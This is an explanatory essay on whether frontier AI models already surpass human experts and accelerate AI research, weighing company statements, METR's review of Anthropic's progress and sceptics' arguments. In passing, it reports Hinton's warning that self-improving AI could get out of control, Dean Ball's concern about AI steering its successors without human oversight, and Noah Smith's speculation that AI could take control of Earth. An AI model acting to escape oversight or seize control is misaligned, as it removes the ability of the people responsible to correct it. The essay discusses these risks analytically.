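# Do frontier AI systems already surpass human experts and speed up AI research? The claims and the evidence

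## What is being claimed, and what counts as evidence

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it. In 2026 the best-known ones come from OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). These models learn from very large amounts of text and other data and produce text and computer code. Developers increasingly run them as agents, using software that gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and lets it take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.

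Two claims about frontier AI systems spread beyond specialists in 2026. The first is that they already outperform human experts, and the second is that they already help to build better models, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). Politicians have started to respond. In September, Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, announced a bill to ban self-improving AI, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Whether such a ban would apply to anything that exists today depends on what people mean by "self-improving AI", and public statements that autumn differed considerably on this.

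Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters on 3 September that he personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he ended the briefing on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, by welcoming them to "the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that this definition requires both breadth and autonomy, and that OpenAI did not make Brockman's remark a formal claim in its launch materials. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

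On 16 September, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors, according to Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Hinton is a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. After the briefing, he told reporters, "AI has now reached the point where AI is designing better AI." He added that it would get out of control unless people acted (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026).

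Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, followed in October, saying in a round-table discussion of the company's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Business Insider reported this on 15 October, according to IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sounded more cautious in an interview the same month: "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI". Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports both remarks.

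### Four claims in one

Taken together, the statements contain at least four claims:

- Models do better than experts on some tasks.
- Models do better than experts across most intellectual work.
- The use of AI makes AI research go faster.
- That speed-up feeds itself: better models speed up research further, and the research yields still better models sooner.

Each of these can be true while the next one is false. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 could do almost nothing else, so superiority at one task need not extend to intellectual work in general. Ekonomist's *Yeni modeli Astra'yı duyurdu*, citing the Guardian, reports that Brockman pointed to models that solve century-old mathematical problems and can also help the economy and private life, and concluded that it is not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era has begun. The mathematics may be entirely sound, but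 it is evidence only about mathematics, and the conclusion about most other work needs separate evidence.

Even if a model could out-think experts in nearly every field, AI research might not speed up. For example, the model might propose fifty excellent experiments a day to a laboratory where other teams had booked every chip for the next three months, so the experiments would have to wait.

Research can also go faster without the speed-up feeding itself. In an invented example, a company needs twelve months to produce a new generation of its model, and AI assistance cuts this to nine. If the following generations also take nine months each, the company has made a one-time gain from a better tool, much as programmers did when software began to translate their instructions into machine code. If the speed-up fed itself, the times would look more like nine months, then seven, then five. The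 fear of this goes back to 1966, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once a machine could design better machines, as Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) recounts.

Faster AI research does not require general superiority, though, because a model that writes excellent code and is mediocre at everything else might well speed it up. It does not require full automation either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a document under its Frontier Safety Framework, treats the acceleration and the automation of AI research as separate capabilities.

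Brin and Pichai hardly disagree once these claims are separated. Brin explained the treadmill by saying that "our researchers and the model work hand in hand to make the next version", which is about the use of AI in research and perhaps the speed of that research. Pichai was talking about the point where the process no longer needs people. Hinton's sentence about AI designing better AI is true on a weak reading if models merely contribute to the design. His warning about losing control depends on the much stronger claim that the speed-up keeps going.

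### Which expert, and surpassed in what

"Better than human experts" can mean different things depending on the expert and the measure. The expert may be an average member of a profession, the best specialist in it, or a team with its usual tools. A model may surpass any of these in accuracy, speed, cost or reliability (how rarely it fails badly when it repeats the same kind of work).

A hypothetical task shows how much the choice matters. A firm has 100 supply contracts, each with one clause that contradicts another, and the job is to find the faulty clauses. Every figure in the table is invented.

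| Who does the work | Faults found, average of ten attempts | Faults found, worst attempt | Time to finish | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lawyer | 75 | 70 | 50 hours | $10,000 |
| Best specialist | 94 | 91 | 40 hours | $30,000 |
| Two lawyers with search software and an AI model | 97 | 95 | 20 hours | $9,000 |
| AI model alone | 88 | 52 | 1 hour | $300 |

The model is more accurate on average than the average lawyer, but less accurate than the specialist and the team. It is much faster and cheaper than all of them. Judged by its worst attempt, it ranks last of the four. Whether AI has overtaken lawyers at contract review therefore depends on the measure and on which lawyers it is compared with.

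The model's cost advantage also shrinks if someone has to check its work, as a firm that cannot tolerate a result of 52 would require. If an average lawyer needs 30 hours for this at $200 an hour, the total cost is $6,300. The unaided lawyer then costs about 1.6 times as much as using the model, down from about 33 times.

The team with tools may be using the model itself. The comparison then tests whether people still add anything to what the model does alone. Comparing a model with the average lawyer is a fair test of whether it performs at a professional level, but testing whether the profession has become dispensable requires comparing it with the team.

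Public claims seldom specify all this. According to Ekonomist, one of Brockman's examples for Astra was a job search that would take a person five hours and that the model finished in 2 minutes and 51 seconds. That is roughly 100 times faster, but it doesn't show whether the person would have found better jobs. The measures can also move in opposite directions from one model to the next. Live Science reports in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra used about 10% fewer output tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) than its predecessor on general intelligence tests. But a task cost about 75% more because OpenAI had raised the price per token.

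### How AI research proceeds

The claims about faster research concern AI R&D, the work of making better models. This work has several stages, and AI may help with some but not others.

Researchers begin by choosing a direction. They might look for better training data, a model design that needs less computing power, or a way to make the model work longer without losing track of its task. Most ideas fail, so it is very valuable to judge well which ones deserve three months of work. They then design a method, deciding what to change, what to hold constant, how large a trial model to use, and what result would count as an improvement. Someone then has to write the code, including the software that feeds data to thousands of chips and recovers when one of them breaks.

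Next, the team tests the idea, usually by training smaller models with and without the change and comparing them. This takes specialised chips, which are scarce even at very rich companies. SMARTmania's *Sergey Brin se vrátil do Googlu* cites insiders interviewed by Business Insider, who say that teams at Google must apply formally for chips and get senior managers' approval, and that some teams trade work for another group's chips. Pichai told Kantrowitz in *Sundar Pichai* that Google's cloud business forgoes short-term revenue because the company gives computing power to frontier development instead of selling it.

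When the experiments finish, researchers analyse the results. A small gain may be noise, or it may vanish in a larger model. Training runs also go wrong in obscure ways, and finding out why takes skill. Finally, the company combines the successful changes in one very large training run, which is the most expensive step and the hardest to repeat. For Astra, OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the calculations, at a site in Texas. Fried also reports OpenAI's statement that Astra was its first model whose training other models played a significant role in supervising, so AI has at least begun to contribute to this stage too.

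Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how unevenly AI can be used across the stages of research. According to iXBT's account of the report, AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's working code, while people remain essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training. The share of code alone would therefore overstate how much of the work AI has taken over. Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research.

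### When a report counts as evidence

Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. Staff reports, test scores and company statistics sometimes point towards the same conclusion, but any that would be just as likely if the conclusion were false add no support for it.

An example with invented numbers shows how to calculate the size of the effect. Before seeing any evidence, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's model designs better AI experiments than the company's own senior researchers.

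The company surveys its staff, and most of them agree with the claim. If the claim is true, such a result is very likely, say 0.9. But it is also likely if the claim is false, say 0.7, because employees enjoy a new tool, remember its best suggestions and know what their employer hopes to hear. Suppose the claim is true at 300 of 1,000 such companies. Then 270 of those 300 get a favourable survey, and so do 490 of the other 700. The claim is true at 270 of the 760 companies with favourable surveys, so a favourable survey raises the probability that the claim is true from 30% to about 36%.

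A sealed blind test gives much stronger evidence. Outsiders write new research problems and keep them secret until the day of the test. The model and the researchers both submit designs, and judges grade them without knowing who wrote which. If the claim is true, the model has an 80% chance of winning rather than 100%, because bad luck or a small sample can hide a real advantage. If the claim is false, it has a 10% chance. Among the 1,000 companies, this gives 240 wins where the claim is true and 70 where it is false, so the claim is true in about 77% of the 310 wins.

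In symbols, with p for the starting belief, a for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and b for its probability if the claim is false:

new belief = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The ratio of a to b does the work. It is about 1.3 for the survey and 8 for the blind test.

An unfavourable survey would change the reader's belief more than a favourable one. If most employees denied that the model was better, the reader's belief would fall from 30% to 12.5%, because such a denial is three times as likely when the claim is false. Five surveys of the same enthusiastic staff would share the same bias, so they would not count as five independent observations. Much of the disagreement over AI in research is about b, the probability that employees would praise the model even if the claim were false, so people can agree on every fact and still draw different conclusions. A reader who thinks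 that employees would praise the model regardless sets both probabilities at 0.9 and stays at 30%, while one who trusts them to notice a false claim and sets b at 0.2 arrives at about 66%.

### From anecdote to audit

Kinds of evidence can be put in a rough order by how well they keep b down, with the weakest first.

Anecdotes are the weakest evidence because somebody selects them. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra quoted a manager at Harvey, a legal AI company, who compared the model's approach to that of "a discerning lawyer". A launch announcement is unlikely to quote disappointed customers. However, if a model proves an open mathematical problem and anyone can check the proof, that single case is enough to show that models beat experts on some task, though it adds very little support for the claim about most intellectual work.

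Self-reports cover more because a company can count things across its whole staff, but the company also chooses what to count. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) explains that "leads" means the model can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. A different definition would give a different percentage. Pichai has said that Google's own figure for code from AI is now "meaningless" because AI influences every piece of code the company touches. Companies can also change figures after publishing them. Live Science reports that two doctoral researchers at Stanford, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, objected when OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it invents facts, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back.

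A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It removes some of that freedom because every model faces the same questions, but testers can still choose the test conditions. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on one benchmark depending on its harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory during a test. A model that scores well on short, tidy tasks may not do as well on long, untidy ones.

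In a randomized trial, chance decides which people or tasks get AI assistance. Keen users and easy tasks are then split about evenly between the two groups, so a large enough difference in results is hard to attribute to anything but the AI. No other method isolates a cause as well. But trials take months, and the models may be out of date when the results appear. Trials also measure uplift, which is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it, and a researcher getting more coding done in an afternoon doesn't show that the field is progressing faster.

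Outcome trends address that progress directly. If AI use makes AI research faster, better models should eventually arrive sooner than the earlier trend would suggest. Staff enthusiasm can't substitute for that evidence. Ranking outcome trends above trials is debatable, though, because a trend has many possible causes. Argon, for instance, lies above Google DeepMind's own trend line, which the company attributes to more investment and computing power, according to iXBT. Establishing the cause of a trend therefore requires other evidence, ideally from trials.

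An outside audit is the strongest evidence, provided that the auditors have access to unpublished models and raw records, no stake in the result and the right to publish what they find. It serves mainly as a check on all the other kinds of measurement. Parts of such a system exist. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, including their cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. To find out whether a laboratory's research has sped up, auditors would have to go beyond testing models and see its experiment logs, chip use, and project start and end dates.

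### Why the interests of companies matter

Most of the information about AI's role in AI research comes from the firms that do the research, and they profit from certain answers. Their most obvious interest is in selling their products. OpenAI presented Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" within days of Anthropic announcing that its Fable 5.1 "sets a new standard" in coding and knowledge work, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. The firms also have reason to impress investors. Google's share price fell by 4% on the day the company announced a change of leadership at its AI laboratory, according to Reuters' *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, and a firm that plans to sell new shares has even more reason to look like the leader.

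Warnings can also serve a company's interests, because calling a product dangerously powerful promotes it as powerful and gives the company a reputation for candour. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged when discussing a Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety in *Import AI 407* that some people suspect "galaxy brained marketing" (Clark, 2025). This suspicion applies less to Hinton because he no longer works for Google, but he also lacks an insider's view of the laboratories' current records.

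A company's report can still be true when the company has a commercial interest in the result, but it is weaker evidence. In the arithmetic of the staff survey, the interest raises b, the chance of hearing good news when there is none, and leaves a about the same. A report can also mislead without containing a wrong number. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google's safety report switches which older model it compares Argon with, so that Argon always comes out ahead.

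By the same logic, a statement against the speaker's own interest should count for more. Google DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration, reported in the same month as Brin's remark about the treadmill, seems to be only partly such a statement. The company also had an interest in reporting no acceleration, because the finding supports a low risk rating in a safety report, and a high rating would have invited demands for more safeguards or a later release. The finding rests on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, who would presumably have noticed a large change. It is hard for outsiders to judge how far one interest offsets the other without the survey answers and the laboratory's project records.

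## The case that both claims are already true

Hardly anyone prominent defends both claims in full. Their best-known supporters each argue mainly for one, so the strongest case for both combines several people's arguments.

Brockman makes the broadest claim about ability. At Astra's launch, he said the model can do anything a person can do with a computer, according to Ekonomist. He also predicted that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, Hindustan Times reports. He retreated somewhat when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him as saying that the term no longer triggers anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and is more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. The claim about computer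 work is more useful because anyone with access to Astra can test it by looking for tasks the model can't do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims less about ability and more about speed. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He said that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, and that companies should therefore slow down and let outside evaluators work inside them. In January he had written that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor autonomously, as quoted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. He evidently doesn't think this has happened yet, because in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed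 speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. In the same essay he described AI as surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain", which is a weaker claim than saying it surpasses them in every domain.

Amodei's call for limits goes against his company's commercial interest, which makes his claim somewhat more credible. But Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public for the first time that November, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

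In May, his co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system that can train a more powerful successor with no human involved at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. In October, introducing a lecture he had given at an International Monetary Fund meeting, he wrote in *Import AI 477* (2026) that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", a period in which machines improve technology too fast for people to foresee what comes next. This sounds more final than his forecast, which left a 40% chance that no such system would exist by the end of 2028. In June, he and his colleague Marina Favaro also wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement was not here yet and not inevitable.

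Hinton thinks lawmakers have "maybe a year" to act, NDTV Profit reports. He said many researchers now expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a few years, where they used to say decades. His warning is therefore partly based on other researchers' judgement and shouldn't count as a fully independent observation. Mowshowitz, the commentator who criticised Google's safety report, gives a shorter timeline than Clark. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

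The economist Noah Smith argues only for superiority. His argument would stand even if AI had never helped anyone to do AI research.

### Why "surpass" might already fit

The argument for superiority goes like this:

1. The best models match or beat specialists on the hardest tests available.
2. They are also much faster and cheaper than specialists, and they cover far more fields.
3. They do some things badly, but so do people, and nobody thinks that this disqualifies people.
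4. It is therefore fair to say that AI has surpassed human experts.

The test scores are impressive but mixed. OpenAI says that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests skill at building attacks on software. On ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar puzzle games, it needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels, according to Business Standard, although a typical tester is not a specialist. The same model scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows, so the tasks that are hardest for people are not always hardest for models. Models also trailed humans on PostTrainBench, a specialist test of how well they can improve another model by training it further. The best systems had reached only about half the human score when Clark made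 his forecast in May.

Smith's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an essay in his newsletter Noahpinion, bases its case on speed and breadth instead. Computers overtook people at memory and calculation decades ago. In the 1970s, mathematicians proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check more cases than a person could by hand. People didn't call such machines intelligent, because they couldn't use language or handle concepts. Smith argues that language models have now added those abilities at roughly the human level while keeping the machines' old advantages, so they can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and work on a proof without sleeping.

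On this view, a model doesn't need better judgement than an expert to be superhuman. Smith suspects that it may never have much better judgement, because people may already be close to the limit of how good judgement can be. He says that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, sounds superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch.

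The speed and breadth are hard to dispute. How much expertise comes with them is less clear, because Smith himself says only that AI can extract "many of the basic conclusions" of a literature, and specialists know much more than that about their subject. Speed is also most useful when someone can check the result quickly, as with Smith's main scientific example, the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He quotes a count showing that AI tools had helped move about 100 of them into the "solved" column since October. Most of that help was a kind of literature search, though in at least two cases a model constructed an original and valid proof with little human input. By the time he wrote, the tools had therefore contributed more through long, broad searches than through original ideas, which is roughly what one would expect from his argument.

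He also argues that the things AI still does badly shouldn't disqualify it from counting as intelligent, because human abilities are uneven too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people and do better at some strategic games, and his pet rabbit hears differences between sounds that he can't, but nobody concludes that humans aren't truly intelligent.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands superiority at everything, but it doesn't establish that AI is ahead overall. We rank humans above chimpanzees largely because human strengths turned out to decide who controls the planet, not because we counted the tasks at which each does better. Smith uses much the same standard when he bets that AI could take control of Earth today if it also had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of the chain that produces AI. He admits he might be wrong.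 Even if he is right, AI would need all three first, so humans are still ahead by that standard.

Smith calls AI "superintelligent" because it can do mental work that no human can do. He doesn't claim that it meets the broader standard in OpenAI's Charter, and he says it might not take all human jobs.

### Why AI research might already be faster

The argument that AI already speeds up AI research works by elimination. Models do a growing share of AI R&D, and the people who work with them report large gains. Measured progress has sped up over the same period. Growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, so the most likely remaining cause is the use of AI.

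Few people dispute that models do more of the work than they used to. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years they have gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Clark thinks this matters a great deal because most AI research is what he calls "meat and potatoes" engineering, such as finding faults, adjusting settings and scaling systems up. He cites an internal Anthropic test in which a model must speed up the training of a small language model on an ordinary processor as much as possible. Anthropic's best model of May 2025 made the training 2.9 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 the figure was 52 times. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

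However, that task has a clear score, unlike many research decisions. Clark concedes that no AI system has yet produced anything like the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how far companies have automated research in practice.

The reports of large gains are weaker support. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the company's most capable internal model told colleagues in informal polls that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports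 that METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't an equal gain for the company. The polls suggest that AI helps, but they can't be used to determine by how much.

Better support comes from METR's own estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes the finding more convincing, because reviewers who expect to find little are less likely to report a doubling that isn't there. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that the team hadn't expected it, since people at the companies had been saying much the same thing for months. However, the estimate covers only well-specified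 tasks and one company's models, and Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own research.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the change. But AI is not the only other possible cause, since better ideas from people, better data or a larger staff could also speed up research. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began, whereas Amodei says AI has driven much faster progress only since about the summer of 2026. The last step of the argument, attributing the acceleration to AI, therefore depends on how METR weighed the possible causes, and it is the hardest step for outsiders to check.

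### Models that outsiders can't see

Supporters of the case say that much of this is hard to see from outside because companies use models they haven't released, so anyone who judges by public models is judging by older ones. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that companies also run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users have, so they can do more even with the same model.

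Much of this is right. The Indian Express reports that METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026. According to KSL, METR also found that the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. Even released models can improve without most people noticing. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) points out that chatbots already answered the average question well enough, so the year's largest gains came in coding agents, which most people never use. Favaro and Clark argue that public benchmarks can show what a model can do, but only evidence from inside the companies can show how much it speeds up its maker's research.

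A constant release delay, however, can hide only recent changes in the rate of progress. If a company always releases its models six months after finishing them, outsiders see each improvement six months late, but over the years they measure the same rate of progress as the company does. They miss only changes from the last six months. The delay would have to keep growing to hide more than that.

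Anthropic's figures fit this quite well. The company had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in its technical report on the Haiku 5.5 model, Infobae reports. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference is small compared with METR's margin of error of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models also make it much harder to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace, because progress has stayed fast since Mythos. He writes that one could argue this from the public models alone.

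People can use unreleased models to dismiss almost any unwelcome result. If a public model fails at a research task, a supporter can reply that the company has a better one. Outsiders can't test this reply until the company releases the model or lets someone examine it, so before then it shouldn't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust the company.

METR examined Anthropic's models, but the public can't fully check its work. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the conclusions harder to check. He said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable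 concern for someone who believes the acceleration is real and dangerous, but a company protecting a weak claim could give the same explanation. Mowshowitz, who finds the conclusions convincing, wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

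## The case that they are partly true, or not yet shown

Several people with the best access to the evidence make more limited claims than Brockman or Hinton. They accept that models beat people at some tasks and that AI makes research measurably faster, but think people still supply the direction and judgement. A more sceptical group thinks the public evidence doesn't yet show that AI speeds up research, let alone that it is generally better than human experts.

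### Superhuman at some tasks, helpful in research

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, takes a more limited view of Astra's ability. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the foundation had tested. Live Science reports that it took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers on average. But Kamradt also wrote that the foundation doesn't claim Astra is AGI. Unlike most real work, the games are closed and deterministic, meaning that the same move always has the same effect. The foundation had already said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

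McCandlish takes a similar position on research, writing in response to METR's report that AI makes Anthropic's research faster but that he can't easily put a number on the gain, according to ETV Bharat. METR concluded that AI can't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report as saying that these researchers told METR the gains come mainly from AI assisting people. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, which implies that it doesn't have one now.

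This view can explain why Anthropic's employees report a 12-fold gain while METR finds the company's models improving only about twice as fast. If people still make the decisions that the rest of the work waits for, AI shortens only part of the schedule, and the company gains much less than its employees do. But the gap could also appear because employees exaggerated their gains, so it doesn't prove the view.

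Dean Ball, a policy writer who recently joined OpenAI and says he speaks only for himself, uses the term "weak recursion" in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* for a technology being a key input to its own improvement. He notes that AI researchers have long used AI this way. He contrasts this with AI controlling the development of its successors under little or no practical human oversight, which he wants laws to prevent. People who hold the intermediate view think weak recursion is well under way but the stronger kind hasn't arrived.

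Anthropic moved closer to the stronger claim about speed in November. Its safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" at double the normal pace. In a share-sale filing of 2 November, the company warned that it might soon reach the threshold. METR published its report three days later, and the version of 10 November treated the threshold as already reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The company said it had reassessed the risk, partly because it expects the next models to speed up progress further. It did not claim that AI could now improve itself without people.

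METR's independence matters because the intermediate view relies heavily on its judgement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, says that Anthropic commissioned the report and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also needs companies' goodwill for access to them. METR did contradict Anthropic, which had said in August that its models had not reached the company's early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. This disagreement is only modest evidence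 of independence, because a company about to sell shares may not mind hearing that its products are improving faster than it had said.

The intermediate view, that people still supply the judgement, is also hard to test because it would remain true even if their share of the judgement shrank to almost nothing. METR reports signs that autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role, so testing the view requires a measure of how much people still decide.

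### What the sceptics doubt

The best-known sceptics have different doubts, and some of these doubts are compatible with much faster AI research.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, and they object to treating it as something like a separate species. In his July 2026 keynote lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that this framework holds unless there is a sudden break, for example through recursive self-improvement. AI research is therefore the most important test of their position.

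AI as Normal Technology mainly argues that tests mostly cover tasks whose results are easy to check, while much of AI research is open-ended. A researcher may not know for months whether an idea is working, and may have to go back and try something unusual. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a small experiment in which human experts rejected both research papers that agents had produced. It predicts quick progress wherever a computer can measure success, such as in making existing models cheaper to run, but says this probably won't speed up AI research as a whole.

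Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, disagrees. He argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which models suddenly became very good, because both contain many easy discoveries for anyone persistent enough to look. The comparison seems right for the engineering side of research but is weaker for choosing a direction, because a change that improves a small model may not help a large one, while a valid proof stays valid.

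Narayanan and Kapoor also expect bottlenecks that nobody has noticed yet because something else is currently slower. Few people saw how much AI companies would need new power supplies until the companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a job that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. If AI does half of the work a hundred times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the job still takes 50.5% of the original time, which is less than twice as fast. METR looked for bottlenecks that would take effect within 12 months and found no convincing evidence of any, but its view changed several times during the assessment.

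In a note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, and that even automating the whole process needn't produce faster progress. His argument doesn't rely on the present failings of agents, which he thinks developers might overcome soon. He points to programming, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. They still need programmers and release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are much better off. He predicts that people will keep the work that nobody can specify as a task, so they will still limit the pace when AI does everything else. He welcomes this because it keeps people in control.

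Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, is more concerned with reliability. METR's best-known graph shows the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Marcus objects that the graph requires only a 50% success rate and covers only software tasks. If a job consists of three such tasks and each succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the model finishes the whole job in only one of eight attempts on average.

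But a low success rate matters much less when the results are easy to check. With five independent attempts at a task, the model has a 97% chance of getting it right at least once. The value of an unreliable model therefore depends on how easy it is to recognise a good answer, as Narayanan and Kapoor also stress.

Marcus also suspects that some of the gains come from connecting models to conventional software rather than from better models, according to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, a machine-written summary of his argument. The source of the gains matters for theories of intelligence but hardly for the speed of AI research, because researchers use the model and the software together.

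Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. He thinks a system that learns mainly by predicting text doesn't come to understand the physical world well or learn to plan its actions in it. If he is right, the claim that AI broadly surpasses people is false for language models. But they could still help researchers work twice as fast, and might even help find the different design he thinks is necessary.

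In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress, that AI could automate only short stretches of research, and that diminishing returns would weaken any feedback. METR's report is strong evidence against his first point, though it doesn't refute it for the whole industry. METR included unreleased models from a single company, and its estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier pace when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, by contrast, accept that progress has sped up but find that each further step costs more, Noahpinion reports.

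Narayanan's July lecture and Naam's September arguments predate METR's report, so they don't address it. Hyperdimensional reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind and David Holtz of OpenAI, both speaking for themselves, responded to it directly and remained sceptical. But Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the report changed the minds of some experts who had thought self-improving AI was further away.

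### The sceptical argument, premise by premise

The sceptics' points combine into a single argument:

1. Test scores overstate what models can do.
2. Employees overstate how much AI helps them.
3. Counts of output, such as the amount of code, don't measure progress.
4. Faster progress can have causes other than AI.
5. The public case for both claims rests mainly on evidence of these kinds.
6. The claims are therefore not yet shown.

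The conclusion follows only if these faults are large enough to explain the evidence. An inflated score can still indicate considerable ability, so most of the disagreement is about how large the faults are.

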